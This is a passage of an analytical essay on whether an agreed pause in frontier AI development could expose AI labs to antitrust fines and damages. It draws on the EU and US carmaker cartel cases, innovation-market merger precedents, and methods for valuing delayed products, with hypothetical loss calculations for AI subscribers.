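BMW complained that the Commission had entered "uncharted legal territory" and that a 20 percent discount for novelty was too small. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Breaks New Ground by Fining German Carmakers* cites a 2014 decision against Motorola over its enforcement of patents, in which the Commission imposed no fine because the law was unsettled. Wolters Kluwer defends the smaller discount for the carmakers because the treaty explicitly mentions technical development. AI labs could hardly expect a discount for novelty now that the carmakers' case has set a precedent.

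If an AI lab with €1 billion a year in relevant European sales joined a six-month pause, the same percentages would produce a fine of €240 million before any reductions, made up of €80 million for the duration and €160 million as a deterrent. The fine would not depend on how much the missing model was worth to customers. Hua and Belfield note that EU competition law applies to foreign companies with customers in the EU and that fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

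Customers who want compensation still have to measure their loss. Wolters Kluwer considered damages suits very likely after the decision, because the Commission's finding binds the companies in later cases. Under the EU's 2014 Damages Directive, national courts presume that a cartel caused harm unless the companies prove otherwise, and they may estimate the amount when exact proof is too difficult. The presumption does not cover cartels that ended before the directive's deadline in December 2016, so it does not apply to the AdBlue case. It would cover a pause that AI labs agreed on today, but a court would still need some basis for the amount.

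### The American suits over German cars

In 2017, after press reports about the German carmakers' meetings, American consumers and car dealers sued the companies in the federal trial court for northern California. They mainly argued that the companies had agreed to avoid an "arms race" in innovation so that each could keep its market share, and that buyers therefore overpaid for cars that improved too slowly. The dealers were in the best position to seek federal damages under *Illinois Brick* because they bought directly from the manufacturers. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the dealers' case, and a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the dismissal in *In re German Automotive Manufacturers Antitrust Litigation* (2021).

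The innovation claim failed because the dealers had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy that broad, so the judges never had to consider how much better the cars might have been without one. Some of the dealers' examples lacked factual detail. Others concerned technology found mostly in European cars, or were too narrow to suggest an agreement covering most aspects of a car's development. The dealers also alleged that the companies coordinated their major product updates, but the judges thought this could just as easily be lawful, since companies with few rivals naturally watch each other.

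*Buist* looks stronger on this point because the executives publicly endorsed slowing AI development as a whole, and their companies sell the affected products in the United States.

The judges did examine a claim of overpayment in another part of the case. The dealers alleged that the carmakers had conspired to pay higher prices for steel and that this made cars more expensive. The judges found no credible injury because the dealers alleged no facts suggesting that car prices rose during the supposed conspiracy or fell after it ended.

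That reasoning would seriously weaken AI subscribers' case if a court applied it to a slowdown, because a subscription can cost $20 before, during and after one. But unlike an agreement about the cost of steel, which should affect prices, an agreement to slow down should affect quality, so subscribers would do better to rely on the quality-adjusted price. The judges also designated the steel ruling as non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts.

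The dealers' third claim was that the companies had agreed not to develop electric vehicles. But the dealers acknowledged that three of the defendants had launched plug-in or hybrid cars during the alleged conspiracy, and that a carmaker outside it did not release its first fully electric car until 2018. The judges therefore decided that the defendants' slowness was not suspicious enough to suggest an agreement. Comparing the defendants with an outsider could also help to measure harm, because if an unrestrained company moved no faster, the agreement may not have delayed anything. The comparison would be less convincing if the outsider was slow for its own reasons, or felt less pressure because its rivals were slow.

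The Commission's decision three months earlier did not save the dealers' case. The judges said the dealers had not explained how alleged violations of European law involving cars sold in Europe made their claims about American cars plausible. A European decision against AI labs might help American subscribers more, because the labs generally sell the same models on both continents.

### Safety features and capabilities

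The carmakers allegedly held back technology that mainly protects people other than the buyer. According to the smog plaintiffs, the companies believed pollution controls would raise the price of a car without making buyers want it more. If a device added $50 to the price and the average buyer would have paid only $10 for it, omitting it made the average buyer $40 better off. A measure of consumer surplus that covered only car buyers would show a gain from the alleged conspiracy, even though the dirtier air harmed everyone who breathed it.

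An AI pause reverses this. Subscribers lose capabilities they would have paid for, and if the pause prevents accidents or cyberattacks, much of the benefit goes to people who have never used the product. An estimate of customers' losses would omit most of that benefit.

The smog plaintiffs also alleged that each carmaker feared a rival would be first to perfect a pollution control and would win exclusive contracts with government buyers. If company documents confirmed this fear, they would be good evidence, much like the AI lab staff's July statement in *Buist*, that competition would have pushed at least one carmaker to move sooner.

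## Defining a market for research: from GM/ZF (1993) to Illumina/Grail (2023)

None of the judges in the carmaker cases had to define the market the companies had restricted. A plaintiff who challenges an AI pause under the rule of reason would probably have to define one. Economists normally define a market by asking what customers would switch to, but customers cannot switch away from a model that nobody has built. Since the early 1990s, American and European enforcers have dealt with this problem, almost always in merger cases, by looking at the firms trying to develop a product instead of its potential buyers.

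### Gilbert and Sunshine's procedure

In 1995 two senior Justice Department officials, Richard Gilbert and Steven Sunshine, published a procedure for deciding whether a merger would harm research. They used the term "innovation market", or research and development market, for the firms able to develop a given new product. The economist Richard Rapp, in *The Misapplication Of The Innovation Market Approach To Merger Analysis* (1995), criticized the idea but set out the procedure in detail:

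1. Identify the research that overlaps. The enforcer looks for projects at both companies that could improve the same products, and ignores research that is unlikely to affect anything customers buy.
2. Identify who else could do this research, including firms that could start soon. The procedure applies only if the research needs specialized assets, such as a testing facility or rare technical knowledge. Otherwise almost anyone could join in.
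3. Check whether products already on sale would discourage the merged company from cutting research. If it would lose more profit to rivals than it saved, it has no reason to cut.
4. Measure how concentrated the research is and how the merger changes the incentive to invest. Shares can reflect research spending, production or assets. If every competitor is equally likely to succeed, each gets an equal share.
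5. Consider whether the merged company would do better research, for example by combining skills or avoiding duplicated work.

The Justice Department and the FTC adopted a similar definition that year in their guidelines on licensing intellectual property. Their definition adapts the hypothetical monopolist test by asking whether a single owner of all the relevant research could profitably slow it down. Suppose one company owned every effort to train frontier models and spent $100 billion a year on them. Cutting that by 10 percent would save $10 billion. If slower progress drove away customers worth $4 billion in profit, the cut would be profitable, and frontier training would count as a market. If it drove away customers worth $15 billion in profit, the enforcer would have to widen the market to include the alternatives those customers chose.

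A company may also want to slow research to protect what it already sells. Gilbert and Melamed (2024), in *Antitrust For Innovation*, trace this idea, known as the replacement effect, to the economist Kenneth Arrow. If a company earns $10 million a year from an old drug and would earn $15 million from a better one that replaced it, the better drug is worth only $5 million a year to that company but the full $15 million to a newcomer. But Gilbert and Melamed add that a dominant seller may still have to keep innovating if several other firms can do the same research.

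### Transmissions and gene therapy

The Justice Department first used the term "innovation market" in November 1993, when it sued to stop General Motors from selling its Allison transmission division to ZF Friedrichshafen, a German rival. The department alleged that the sale would raise prices and reduce innovation (*U.S. Sues GM Over Unit's Sale to German Rival*, Los Angeles Times, 1993). The two companies were the world's largest makers of medium and heavy automatic transmissions for trucks, buses and military vehicles. In the United States, however, they competed in only two narrow product markets (Landman, *Competitiveness, Innovation Policy, and the Innovation Market Myth*, 1998).

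A market based only on American sales would have missed part of the possible harm. An American customer who could buy only from Allison might still benefit if competition with ZF abroad led Allison to improve its designs. The department therefore alleged a worldwide innovation market. According to *Innovation Markets*, it treated the companies' factories as the specialized assets because they were essential for testing new designs.

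The companies abandoned the deal, so no judge ruled on the theory. Rapp thinks the department had enough evidence about existing products to oppose the merger without the theory.

No gene therapy products existed when the FTC reviewed the merger of Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz, the Swiss drug companies that formed Novartis. The FTC considered the companies the two leading commercial developers of gene therapies and alleged that they controlled the patents and know-how anyone would need to sell one. In a settlement that became final in 1997, the companies agreed to license important patents to others.

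The FTC could identify who owned these patents much more reliably than it could predict when the products would arrive. Its complaint cited a forecast of up to $45 billion in gene therapy sales by 2010, but US regulators did not approve a gene therapy until 2017. Similarly, an enforcer might know which labs can train the next frontier model without knowing what it will be worth or when it will be ready.

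### Genzyme and Novazyme

In September 2001 Genzyme, a large biotechnology company, bought Novazyme, a start-up with about 80 employees. They were the only two companies still researching enzyme replacements for Pompe disease, a rare and often fatal muscle disorder that had no treatment. The FTC investigated the merger but closed the investigation in January 2004 by a vote of 3 to 1, with one commissioner not participating.

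FTC chairman Timothy Muris argued that counting research programs could not settle the Genzyme merger case (*Statement of Chairman Timothy J. Muris*, 2004). Economists who testified at FTC hearings in 1995 had found no general causal link between competition and innovation. He concluded that the FTC had to ask whether Genzyme would have less reason to invest after the merger, and whether it could do the research better.

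He did not think the companies had been racing, because that would have required at least one of them to believe that changing its spending would significantly change its chance of finishing first. The investigation found no evidence that either company believed this. Novazyme hoped to make a better drug than Genzyme's, but not necessarily an earlier one.

The bigger worry was that Genzyme would succeed with its own drug and then delay Novazyme's. American law gives the first approved treatment for a rare disease seven years of exclusivity, which only a superior drug can break. If Genzyme waited for that period to end before introducing Novazyme's drug, it might have got fourteen years in total. But Genzyme had promised Novazyme's former shareholders up to $87.5 million if products using Novazyme's technology won approval on time. It had also put Novazyme's chief executive, who had two children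 with Pompe disease, in charge of the research. Muris thought neither decision made sense for a company planning a delay.

He put the chance that Genzyme's own drug would fail at about 25 percent. In that case the merger would probably help patients, because it seemed to have sped up Novazyme's program. If Genzyme's drug succeeded, he saw only a theoretical possibility of delay.

Mozelle Thompson dissented and would have challenged the merger because it eliminated the only rival. Pamela Jones Harbour, who did not vote, thought it might be appropriate to presume harm when a company buys all of its immediate research rivals, unless it can show otherwise. She also saw evidence of a slowdown. Genzyme had first expected Novazyme's technology to take about three years to produce an approved drug, but a year later it expected six to eight. Muris attributed the schedule changes to the difficulty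 of the research.

Genzyme's own drug became the first approved treatment for Pompe disease in 2006 (AMDA, *FDA Approves Genzyme's Myozyme for All Patients with Pompe Disease*). An improved enzyme from Sanofi, which had bought Genzyme, followed only in 2021. These dates don't show whether an independent Novazyme would have been faster, since it might have failed.

Muris's test for whether firms are racing would probably help the *Buist* subscribers, because the labs' July staff statement suggests that each lab's pace depends on the others'. The FTC also had to guess whether Genzyme would slow its research, whereas the labs' executives have publicly endorsed going slower.

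### Pesticides and cancer tests

When Dow and DuPont merged, the European Commission found that only five companies carried out every stage of pesticide research and development on a global scale: Dow, DuPont, BASF, Bayer and Syngenta. The Commission looked at overlapping products in development and at broader areas of research, such as weedkillers for a particular crop, which it called "innovation spaces". It relied partly on patents and on internal documents suggesting that the merged company would cut research. In 2017 it approved the merger on condition that DuPont sell a major part of its pesticide business, including almost all of its research organization.

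*Dow/DuPont* is probably the most useful of these mergers for an AI plaintiff, because the Commission did not have to name every pesticide the merger might prevent. A frontier model has so many uses that nobody could list how a delay would harm each customer. The internal documents also made the Commission's case more specific than a general theory about concentrated industries.

The clearest American ruling came in *Illumina v. FTC* (2023). Illumina makes machines for reading DNA. It bought Grail, whose Galleri test looks for many kinds of cancer in one blood sample. Other companies developing similar tests needed Illumina's machines. The FTC feared that Illumina would favor Grail by charging these companies more or giving them worse service.

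Illumina argued that the unfinished tests of Grail's rivals could not be in the same market as Grail's test, Galleri, because nobody yet knew whether doctors would regard them as substitutes. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FTC's definition of a market for the research, development and commercialization of such tests, because the companies were already competing to develop and improve them, even though most had nothing to sell. But the court sent the case back because the FTC had applied too strict a standard to Illumina's offer to keep supplying Grail's rivals on fair terms. Illumina then agreed to give up Grail.

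*Illumina* makes it easier to argue that labs compete over models they have not finished. But the FTC could rely on a prediction of harm in that case because the Clayton Act prohibits mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially. A prediction may not be enough under the rule of reason, so a court could accept a market for frontier research and still find that the plaintiff had not shown harm in it.

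### Objections to innovation markets

Rapp's main objection is that the procedure depends on two doubtful assumptions: that fewer research efforts lead to less research, and that less research leads to less innovation. Economists have argued about the first assumption since Joseph Schumpeter, who thought large firms with market power could innovate more. Gilbert and Greene (2015), in *Merging Innovation into Antitrust Agency Enforcement of the Clayton Act*, explain that Schumpeter's view is most convincing when rivals can easily copy an invention, because a larger firm then keeps more of the benefit. They say Arrow's opposing view applies better when inventors can protect their work. In Marshall and Parra's (2016) model, weaker competition can increase research and leave consumers better off in the long run.

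Gilbert (2018) concedes that few studies look specifically at how mergers affect innovation. But he and Melamed argue that losing an innovator is more likely to matter when very few remain, or when that innovator was trying something different. Muris also accepted that the FTC should consider innovation markets when there were very few competitors, provided it investigated the facts carefully.

A pause largely avoids the dispute over the first assumption, because the agreement itself requires firms to cut research, whereas in a merger the enforcer has to infer a cut from the number of firms. The second assumption remains a serious problem, because research spending measures the inputs to innovation, not its output. Muris noted that lower spending may only mean that a company has stopped duplicating work. Lifland's estimate for a six-week pretraining delay also suggested that halting one kind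 of work may set progress back by much less than the length of the halt.

Rapp also argues that agreements to restrict research are unstable, because research is secret and cheating is profitable. This is a good reason not to infer a secret agreement from concentration alone, but it applies less to a public pause in which auditors inspect each lab to prevent cheating.

The other major objection is that nobody knows who will enter. Landman argues that companies often don't know what they will try to invent, so an agency cannot list their future rivals. Sunshine came to share some of this caution. In *Innovation Markets Analysis* (2004), he and Lave warned that innovation markets "are not easy to define with confidence".

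Enforcers had a partial answer in the drug cases because a newcomer had to start the approval process from the beginning, which usually meant years of testing. The FTC could therefore be fairly sure who would not catch up in time. *Innovation Market Theory and Practice* proposes tying these markets to something tangible instead of to theory. AI developers face no comparable approval process and can sell a new model within days of finishing it. Computing capacity is tangible but an imperfect guide.

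Landman also says that the agencies never really found a market for innovation, and that the cases they cited concerned future goods, such as the next generation of hand implants. If he is right, the plaintiff in an AI case could define a market for the general-purpose models due in the next year or two, rather than treating innovation itself as a product. That would tie the claim to something customers will eventually buy, but the plaintiff would still have to show which companies were likely to make it.

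Despite these doubts, the agencies continued to raise innovation concerns in merger cases. Gilbert and Greene found that they did so in about a third of their merger challenges from 2004 to 2014, and in nearly all of their challenges in industries that spent heavily on research. The agencies may have been good at choosing harmful mergers, or they may have added innovation to complaints that were really about price. Most merger cases settle, so the figures cannot show which explanation is right.

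### Rules for joint research

Congress had endorsed the idea of research markets before the agencies developed it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to consider competition in "properly defined" markets for research and development, but does not explain how to define one. Landman quotes a Senate report saying that companies' "facilities, technologies, and other assets" matter more than their current market shares. Under the Act, courts must also consider worldwide capacity where appropriate, which would help defendants who want to count Chinese labs.

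In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC gave companies a more practical test in their guidelines on collaborations among competitors. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration for its effect on an innovation market if at least three independent research efforts remained outside it. Each had to have the necessary specialized assets, a reason to do the research, and a project that was a close substitute for the collaboration's. The 1995 licensing guidelines had required four such efforts.

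This protection did not cover agreements illegal per se or bind private plaintiffs. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The number three was a rule of thumb for deciding when to leave companies alone, so having only two outside rivals did not imply that a collaboration was harmful.

The EU exempts many joint research agreements automatically. Under rules that took effect in 2023, competitors can qualify if their combined share of the relevant product and technology markets is at most 25 percent. If the partners do not compete in existing products, no share limit applies during the research, and the exemption lasts seven years after the first sale.

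The Commission had proposed exempting agreements on research into entirely new products only if at least three comparable efforts remained outside the agreement. It dropped that condition but can withdraw the exemption if an agreement substantially restricts competition in innovation. The exemption covers joint research, so it would not protect a simple pause, in which the parties only agree to do less research.

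Joint research on making models safe has a better claim to lenient treatment. Rapp notes that the Justice Department accepted in its 1988 guidelines that some research might succeed only if most or all market participants cooperated. The labs would still have to explain why cooperating on safety required them to develop new capabilities more slowly.

The American agencies are now considering new guidelines. The Justice Department announced an inquiry into which kinds of collaboration and which new technologies needed guidance, and the agencies extended the comment deadline to May 21, 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that they were still working on the update in July. The inquiry has not yet produced a replacement for the old test. A senior US official has said that enforcers need to hear more about AI safety collaborations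 before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

In November the Chamber asked a group of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The labs could request one without waiting for new guidelines, but they would have to describe their plan precisely enough for the department to assess it.

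### Possible markets for AI

A plaintiff could define the market as the training of frontier models. This closely fits the alleged conduct, because the labs would be agreeing about training. But few people buy training itself, so the plaintiff would still have to show that slower training led to a worse or later product.

General-purpose models sold by subscription form a more conventional market, with prices, customers and sales records. This market is also closest to the class that the *Buist* subscribers propose. However, counting chatbot companies can overstate how much independent research exists. Suppose ten companies sell subscriptions. Four are labs that have paused, and the other six rely on those labs' models. All ten then depend on the same four labs for improvements, so a market with many sellers may have no independent research left.

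Developers who build software on AI models usually pay by usage. They might belong in a separate market because they need features, such as reliable automated access, that a chatbot subscription does not provide. Many older or smaller models may be good enough for simple tasks, but the hardest tasks may require a frontier model, and a seller that could identify customers with such tasks might be able to charge them more. How readily customers actually switch is a separate factual question.

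A market for coding would be narrower still. Quality is easier to measure in coding than in general conversation, since an expert can check whether a program works. But a coding company might improve its product by building better tools around an existing model, even while training has stopped. Proof of harm to programmers would also not show that a chatbot's other users were harmed.

A plaintiff could combine these approaches by proposing a market for developing and selling frontier models, modeled on the market in *Illumina*. The plaintiff would use research assets to identify the competitors and actual products to measure the harm. The defendants would probably object that this market lumps together customers with different needs. The plaintiff would then have to show that the same advances in training improve the products all those customers use.

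### Who has the assets to compete

Computing capacity is the most obvious specialized asset, because training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips. An expert can count the chips a company owns or rents, but the relevant figure is the capacity it could devote to training during the pause. A cloud company may have plenty of chips and no intention of training a frontier model, while a small lab with few chips of its own may have a contract for many more.

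Researchers are harder to count and can change employers. Muris noted that Novazyme's program depended heavily on one scientist, William Canfield. If a few people are similarly important to frontier training, they could leave a pausing lab and turn an outsider into a competitor. But they may not be able to continue the research elsewhere if they need the lab's computers, code and unpublished results.

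Data matters less if developers can buy it or generate it with existing models, and more if improvement depends on private records of how customers use a product, which an outsider may not have. None of the three assets is enough alone, so an expert should look for companies that can combine them in time. Which companies belong in the market therefore depends on the length of the agreement. A company that needs a year to build a data center cannot make up for a six-month pause, but it could become a serious competitor during a three-year pause.

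### Concentration in a hypothetical market

Suppose an expert decides that six companies are equally able to train frontier models and assigns each a share of 16.7 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares, or about 1,667. If four of the companies agree on a pause and the expert treats them as one, their combined share is 66.7 percent and the index rises to 5,000.

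Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800. The increase here is more than 3,300 points. The hypothetical pause would also fail the old test for collaborations, since only two independent efforts would remain. But ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank, argued that the concentration thresholds in the draft merger guidelines had no basis in the economics of innovation.

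The figure of 5,000 depends on which companies count as competitors. If the expert included twelve equally capable companies, a pause by four of them would raise the index from 833 to only 1,667, the level at which the original six companies started. Measuring market shares by computing capacity instead of assuming equal shares would change the figures again.

Treating the four companies as one also exaggerates what they have agreed to do, since they may still compete on price, design and customer service. The index would be 5,000 whether they agreed to wait a week or two years, and even if all four had already planned to slow down and the agreement made no difference. If each program counts equally, Genzyme's purchase of Novazyme raised the index for Pompe research from 5,000 to 10,000, the highest possible score, yet the FTC found no likely harm.

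The loss also depends on how likely each company was to succeed. Suppose each of the six has a 30 percent chance of making a particular improvement within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent, and it falls to 51 percent if four stop work for the year. If each company has a 90 percent chance instead, the pause reduces the chance only from almost 100 percent to 99 percent, although the index rises to 5,000 in both cases.

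## Valuing improvements that arrive late: the delay of mobile phones, and of AI models

A court that knows which companies could have built a missing model still has to decide what customers lost by going without it. Economists have faced a similar problem with products that regulators kept off the market for years. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), Jerry Hausman estimated what two such delays cost consumers. His method works well enough for a product that was missing altogether, but it is harder to apply to a pause, because AI subscribers would keep the models they already have.

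### Mobile phones and voice mail

AT&T invented cellular telephones, and the technology was ready for use in the early 1970s. Americans could not buy the service until late 1983, when it started in Chicago. By then, people in Scandinavia and Japan were already using cellular phones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies, had spent years deciding whether AT&T, its rivals or both should get licenses. Hausman put the American delay at seven to ten years.

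Voice mail from local phone companies was also delayed. In 1981 AT&T asked the FCC for permission to offer it, and the FCC refused. The court decree that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from selling it. They launched it in 1990, which Hausman estimates was five to seven years later than they would have otherwise.

Nobody could observe what Americans would have paid for a cellular phone in 1978, so Hausman estimated how demand responded to price after the launch and used that to calculate the price at which nobody would buy. He called this the virtual price, following an idea the economist John Hicks published in 1940. To a customer, a product that is not on sale is much like one on sale at the virtual price, because nobody buys it in either case. The gain from the launch is the area under the demand curve between the virtual price and the price people paid.

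If the demand curve is a straight line, this area is a triangle. About 16 million people subscribed to voice mail at around $8 a month, and Hausman put the virtual price at about $13. Subscribers' gains therefore ranged from zero to $5 a month and averaged $2.50, which comes to $480 million a year for all 16 million.

Hausman preferred a curved demand line, which he estimated from prices and subscriptions in 18 states between 1991 and 1994. It gave a gain of $1.27 billion a year. For cellular phones, he used data from the 30 largest metropolitan areas and estimated a gain of $49.8 billion a year with a curved line, or $24.2 billion with a straight one. The $49.8 billion estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of $22.6 billion.

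An earlier phone would have been more expensive and less useful, so he had to adjust the 1994 figure before applying it to 1983. Assuming a price 50 percent higher, he estimated that consumers lost $33.5 billion in 1983 alone, in 1994 dollars. Assuming demand was also only half as strong, he put the loss at $16.7 billion. He thought the whole delay had cost consumers close to $100 billion.

### Why such estimates can be too high

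Much of the area under a demand curve lies at prices that no seller has ever charged. Ariel Pakes, an economist who commented on Hausman's paper, pointed out that assumptions therefore matter more here than in most studies of demand. *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022) shows how much one of these assumptions matters. Economists often assume a constant elasticity of demand, meaning that a 1 percent price rise always reduces sales by the same percentage. The customers' gain then equals their spending divided by one less than the elasticity. If demand is instead a straight line with the same sales and elasticity at the current price, the gain equals their spending divided by twice the elasticity.

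If 50 million people pay $20 a month for an AI subscription, they spend $12 billion a year. With an elasticity of 2, a constant-elasticity demand curve gives them a gain of $12 billion, and a linear one gives $3 billion. Both curves fit the observed price and sales equally well, so an expert for the subscribers and an expert for the labs could use the same data and differ by a factor of four. Diewert and Feenstra estimated two demand systems from a grocery store's sales of frozen juice, and the gains from new varieties were about six times as large under constant elasticity as under a more flexible form.

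Pakes nevertheless accepted the rough size of Hausman's lower figures. He trusted the straight-line calculations more than the econometrics because he found it easy to believe that the customer who most wanted voice mail would have paid another $5. If anything, he thought the estimated loss from delaying voice mail was too low.

Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, had more doubts about the but-for world. The FCC's plans from 1974 and 1975 would have had a single company run the cellular network in each area, whereas the later rules allowed two, so an earlier launch might have meant a monopoly. Handset prices fell from $2,600 in 1983 to $250 in 1991, so Rosston thought that prices under an earlier launch might have been far more than the assumed 50 percent higher. AI labs could similarly argue that a model released six months sooner would have cost more to run, and that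 they would have charged more for it or limited its use.

An improved AI model also differs from a cellular phone because customers already have something close to it. Hausman had applied his method to such a product in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (1996). When General Mills introduced Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios in 1989, it already sold two other kinds of Cheerios. Hausman still estimated that the new cereal was worth $78.1 million a year to American consumers, or $66.8 million after allowing for higher prices on the older kinds.

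Timothy Bresnahan, who commented on the cereal study, did not believe that such a similar product could be worth so much. He traced the result to Hausman's use of prices in other cities to separate changes in cost from changes in demand. This method works only if demand does not rise or fall across the whole country at once, as it might after a national advertising campaign. If it does, the method understates shoppers' willingness to switch and overstates the new product's value. Hausman's voice mail estimate used the same method, with states instead of cities. The method would work badly for chatbots, because their makers advertise nationally and release new versions to everyone on the same day.

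### What people would want to be paid to give up AI

Economists have valued AI with surveys instead. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for the four largest sellers (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). They and three colleagues have since repeated the survey with larger samples.

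*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked American adults who use AI tools whether they would give them all up for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers then worked out how the share of refusals fell as the offer rose, using 1,491 answers from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

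| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment wanted, per month | about $3 | about $11 |
| US adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the average payment times the number of users times twelve. People who give up AI for a month also save their subscription fee and presumably take that into account, so the payment they want already measures value minus price. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, updates the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026, based on responses from another 2,000 people.

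The average is far above the median because a minority of users want much more money than the rest. In March 2026, 12 percent refused $500. The researchers capped each person's value at $500, so they may have underestimated the total. Even with the cap, this group accounts for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. The offers were also hypothetical, and people who turn down $100 in a survey might well accept it if the offer were real.

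This difference between the average and the median would matter in a class action. A damages expert who multiplied the average by the number of subscribers would credit most of them with a loss that only the heaviest users suffered. The median value was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and people who used AI at work also valued it more.

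### The value of the next improvement

These figures estimate the value of the AI people have now compared with no AI at all. The harm from a pause depends instead on how much more people would value somewhat better AI. Someone who would have to be paid $124 to go without a chatbot for a month might need only $2 to use last spring's version. Half of the $172 billion annual figure, $86 billion, is therefore the loss from switching off every chatbot in the country for six months, not the loss from a six-month pause.

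Changes in the survey results over time look more promising, because models improved considerably between the surveys. The average payment rose by $26.50 in the eight months to March 2026, a rate of about $40 a year, while the median rose at about $12 a year. However, people also had eight more months to find uses for AI and build habits around it, and they might have done much of that with an unchanged model. Nguyen reports that the average value per user fell slightly from March to July 2026, so all the growth in total value came from new users. Models had not become worse, but new users may have cared less about AI than earlier ones and pulled the average down. An expert could use the surveys to support any value from nothing to $40 for a year's improvement, depending on which months they chose.

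There is little direct evidence on what people pay for newer models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median value people placed on AI tools was only $2.90 a month higher among those with access to a paid subscription, which often includes the best models, after adjusting for how often people used AI and other differences. They also found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Both results suggest that typical users do not care much which model they use. But subscriptions also come with higher usage limits, and the researchers asked people about losing every tool at once, so the answers do not show how much someone would mind losing only the newest model.

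Improvements to an existing product can be worth more than a new product. In slides on the benefits of digital goods, Collis estimates that improvements to smartphones, such as better cameras, added 0.63 percentage points a year to US growth, on a measure that includes free and new goods. Facebook, which was a new service, added at most 0.11 points a year.

A similar study of AI would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could offer subscribers money to use only a six-month-old model for a month, make sure they did, and record how much money they required. This would come much closer to the loss in *Buist* than any estimate so far. It would still tend to overstate that loss, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a pause delays a model that subscribers never had.

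Pakes suggested estimating what customers will pay for a product's characteristics rather than for the product itself. A study of existing models might show how much more subscribers pay for fewer errors or the ability to complete longer tasks, and an expert could use those results to price an unreleased model. Hausman's method cannot do this because it needs sales data from after the launch. But a frontier model may well do something no earlier model could, and the expert would again have to guess what customers would pay for capabilities outside the observed range.

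### Adding up a delay

Once an expert has a value for the improvement, the rest is arithmetic. The loss is a sum over months:

Loss = sum over all months of (number of subscribers × (value of the but-for model − value of the actual model))

The values are in dollars per subscriber per month, and the sum runs until the gap closes. The formula assumes that prices stay the same and leaves out any losses that an unsafe model would have caused.

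Suppose 50 million people subscribe, and a year of progress makes a model worth $5 a month more to each of them. All progress then stops for six months. The gap in value between the model subscribers have and the one they would have had grows steadily from zero to $2.50 a month. It averages $1.25 a month, so each subscriber loses $7.50 by the end of the pause.

The total loss depends mostly on what happens after the pause. If developers catch up at once, each subscriber loses only $7.50. If they resume improving at the old rate, they stay six months behind, and each subscriber keeps losing $2.50 a month, which adds $45 over the remaining 18 months of a two-year period.

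| After the six-month pause | Loss per subscriber over 24 months | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers catch up at once | $7.50 | $375 million |
| Developers catch up steadily over a year | $22.50 | $1.1 billion |
| Developers stay six months behind | $52.50 | $2.6 billion |

The largest figure is seven times the smallest, although the agreement, the subscribers and the value of progress are the same in each case. The choice of 24 months is also arbitrary. If the lag never closed, each further year would add $1.5 billion to the estimate, and a court would have to decide when to stop counting.

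The $5 figure is made up. At $40 a year, the highest rate the surveys could support, a lasting lag would cost about $21 billion. The range also depends on the number of subscribers. A quarter of the AI users in the March 2026 survey had access to a paid subscription, which would be about 29 million American adults. With that many subscribers, the range would be roughly $220 million to $1.5 billion.

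### Training halts and release delays

A quick recovery is more plausible when developers delay a release but keep training, because they can build the next model while they wait and then offer customers roughly what they would have had anyway. The cellular phone delay was partly like this. Computer chips improved throughout the 1970s regardless of FCC licensing, so when the service arrived, Americans got the technology of 1983 rather than that of 1973.

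Developers release models at intervals, however, so the loss from a release delay depends on when it starts. If each new model contains six months of progress and is worth $2.50 a month more than the last, a six-month delay that begins on the day a finished model was due costs each subscriber $15, or $750 million in total. A six-month delay that begins the day after a release costs almost nothing, because the next model was not due until the delay ends. The average over all possible starting dates is $7.50 per subscriber, the same as in the smooth version of the example. Developers can therefore greatly reduce their customers' losses by choosing when a pause starts, and a plaintiff should ask which models were about to come out when the agreement began.

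A training halt makes a lasting lag more plausible, because developers start again from where they stopped. But researchers keep developing ideas and testing them on smaller models during the halt, and companies keep installing chips, so training may move faster than before when it resumes. If a six-month halt sets models back by only one month and that lag lasts, the loss in the example falls from $2.6 billion to about $440 million. Lifland's estimate for pretraining also suggests a lag shorter than the halt. A broader agreement that also stopped experiments and the use of AI in research would allow much less catching up.

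The lag could also become more expensive over time. If progress speeds up, so that the second year's improvements are worth $10 a month instead of $5, being six months behind costs $5 a month instead of $2.50. This is quite possible in AI, because better models help to build the next ones. Rivals that keep improving during the pause would reduce the harm, because subscribers could switch to them.

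The reasonable starting point for *Buist* would be to assume a quick recovery for any finished model the companies held back, and a partial lag for any training they agreed not to do. The subscribers would need evidence from the labs' own research to show a full and lasting lag.

### Looking for a slowdown in the test results

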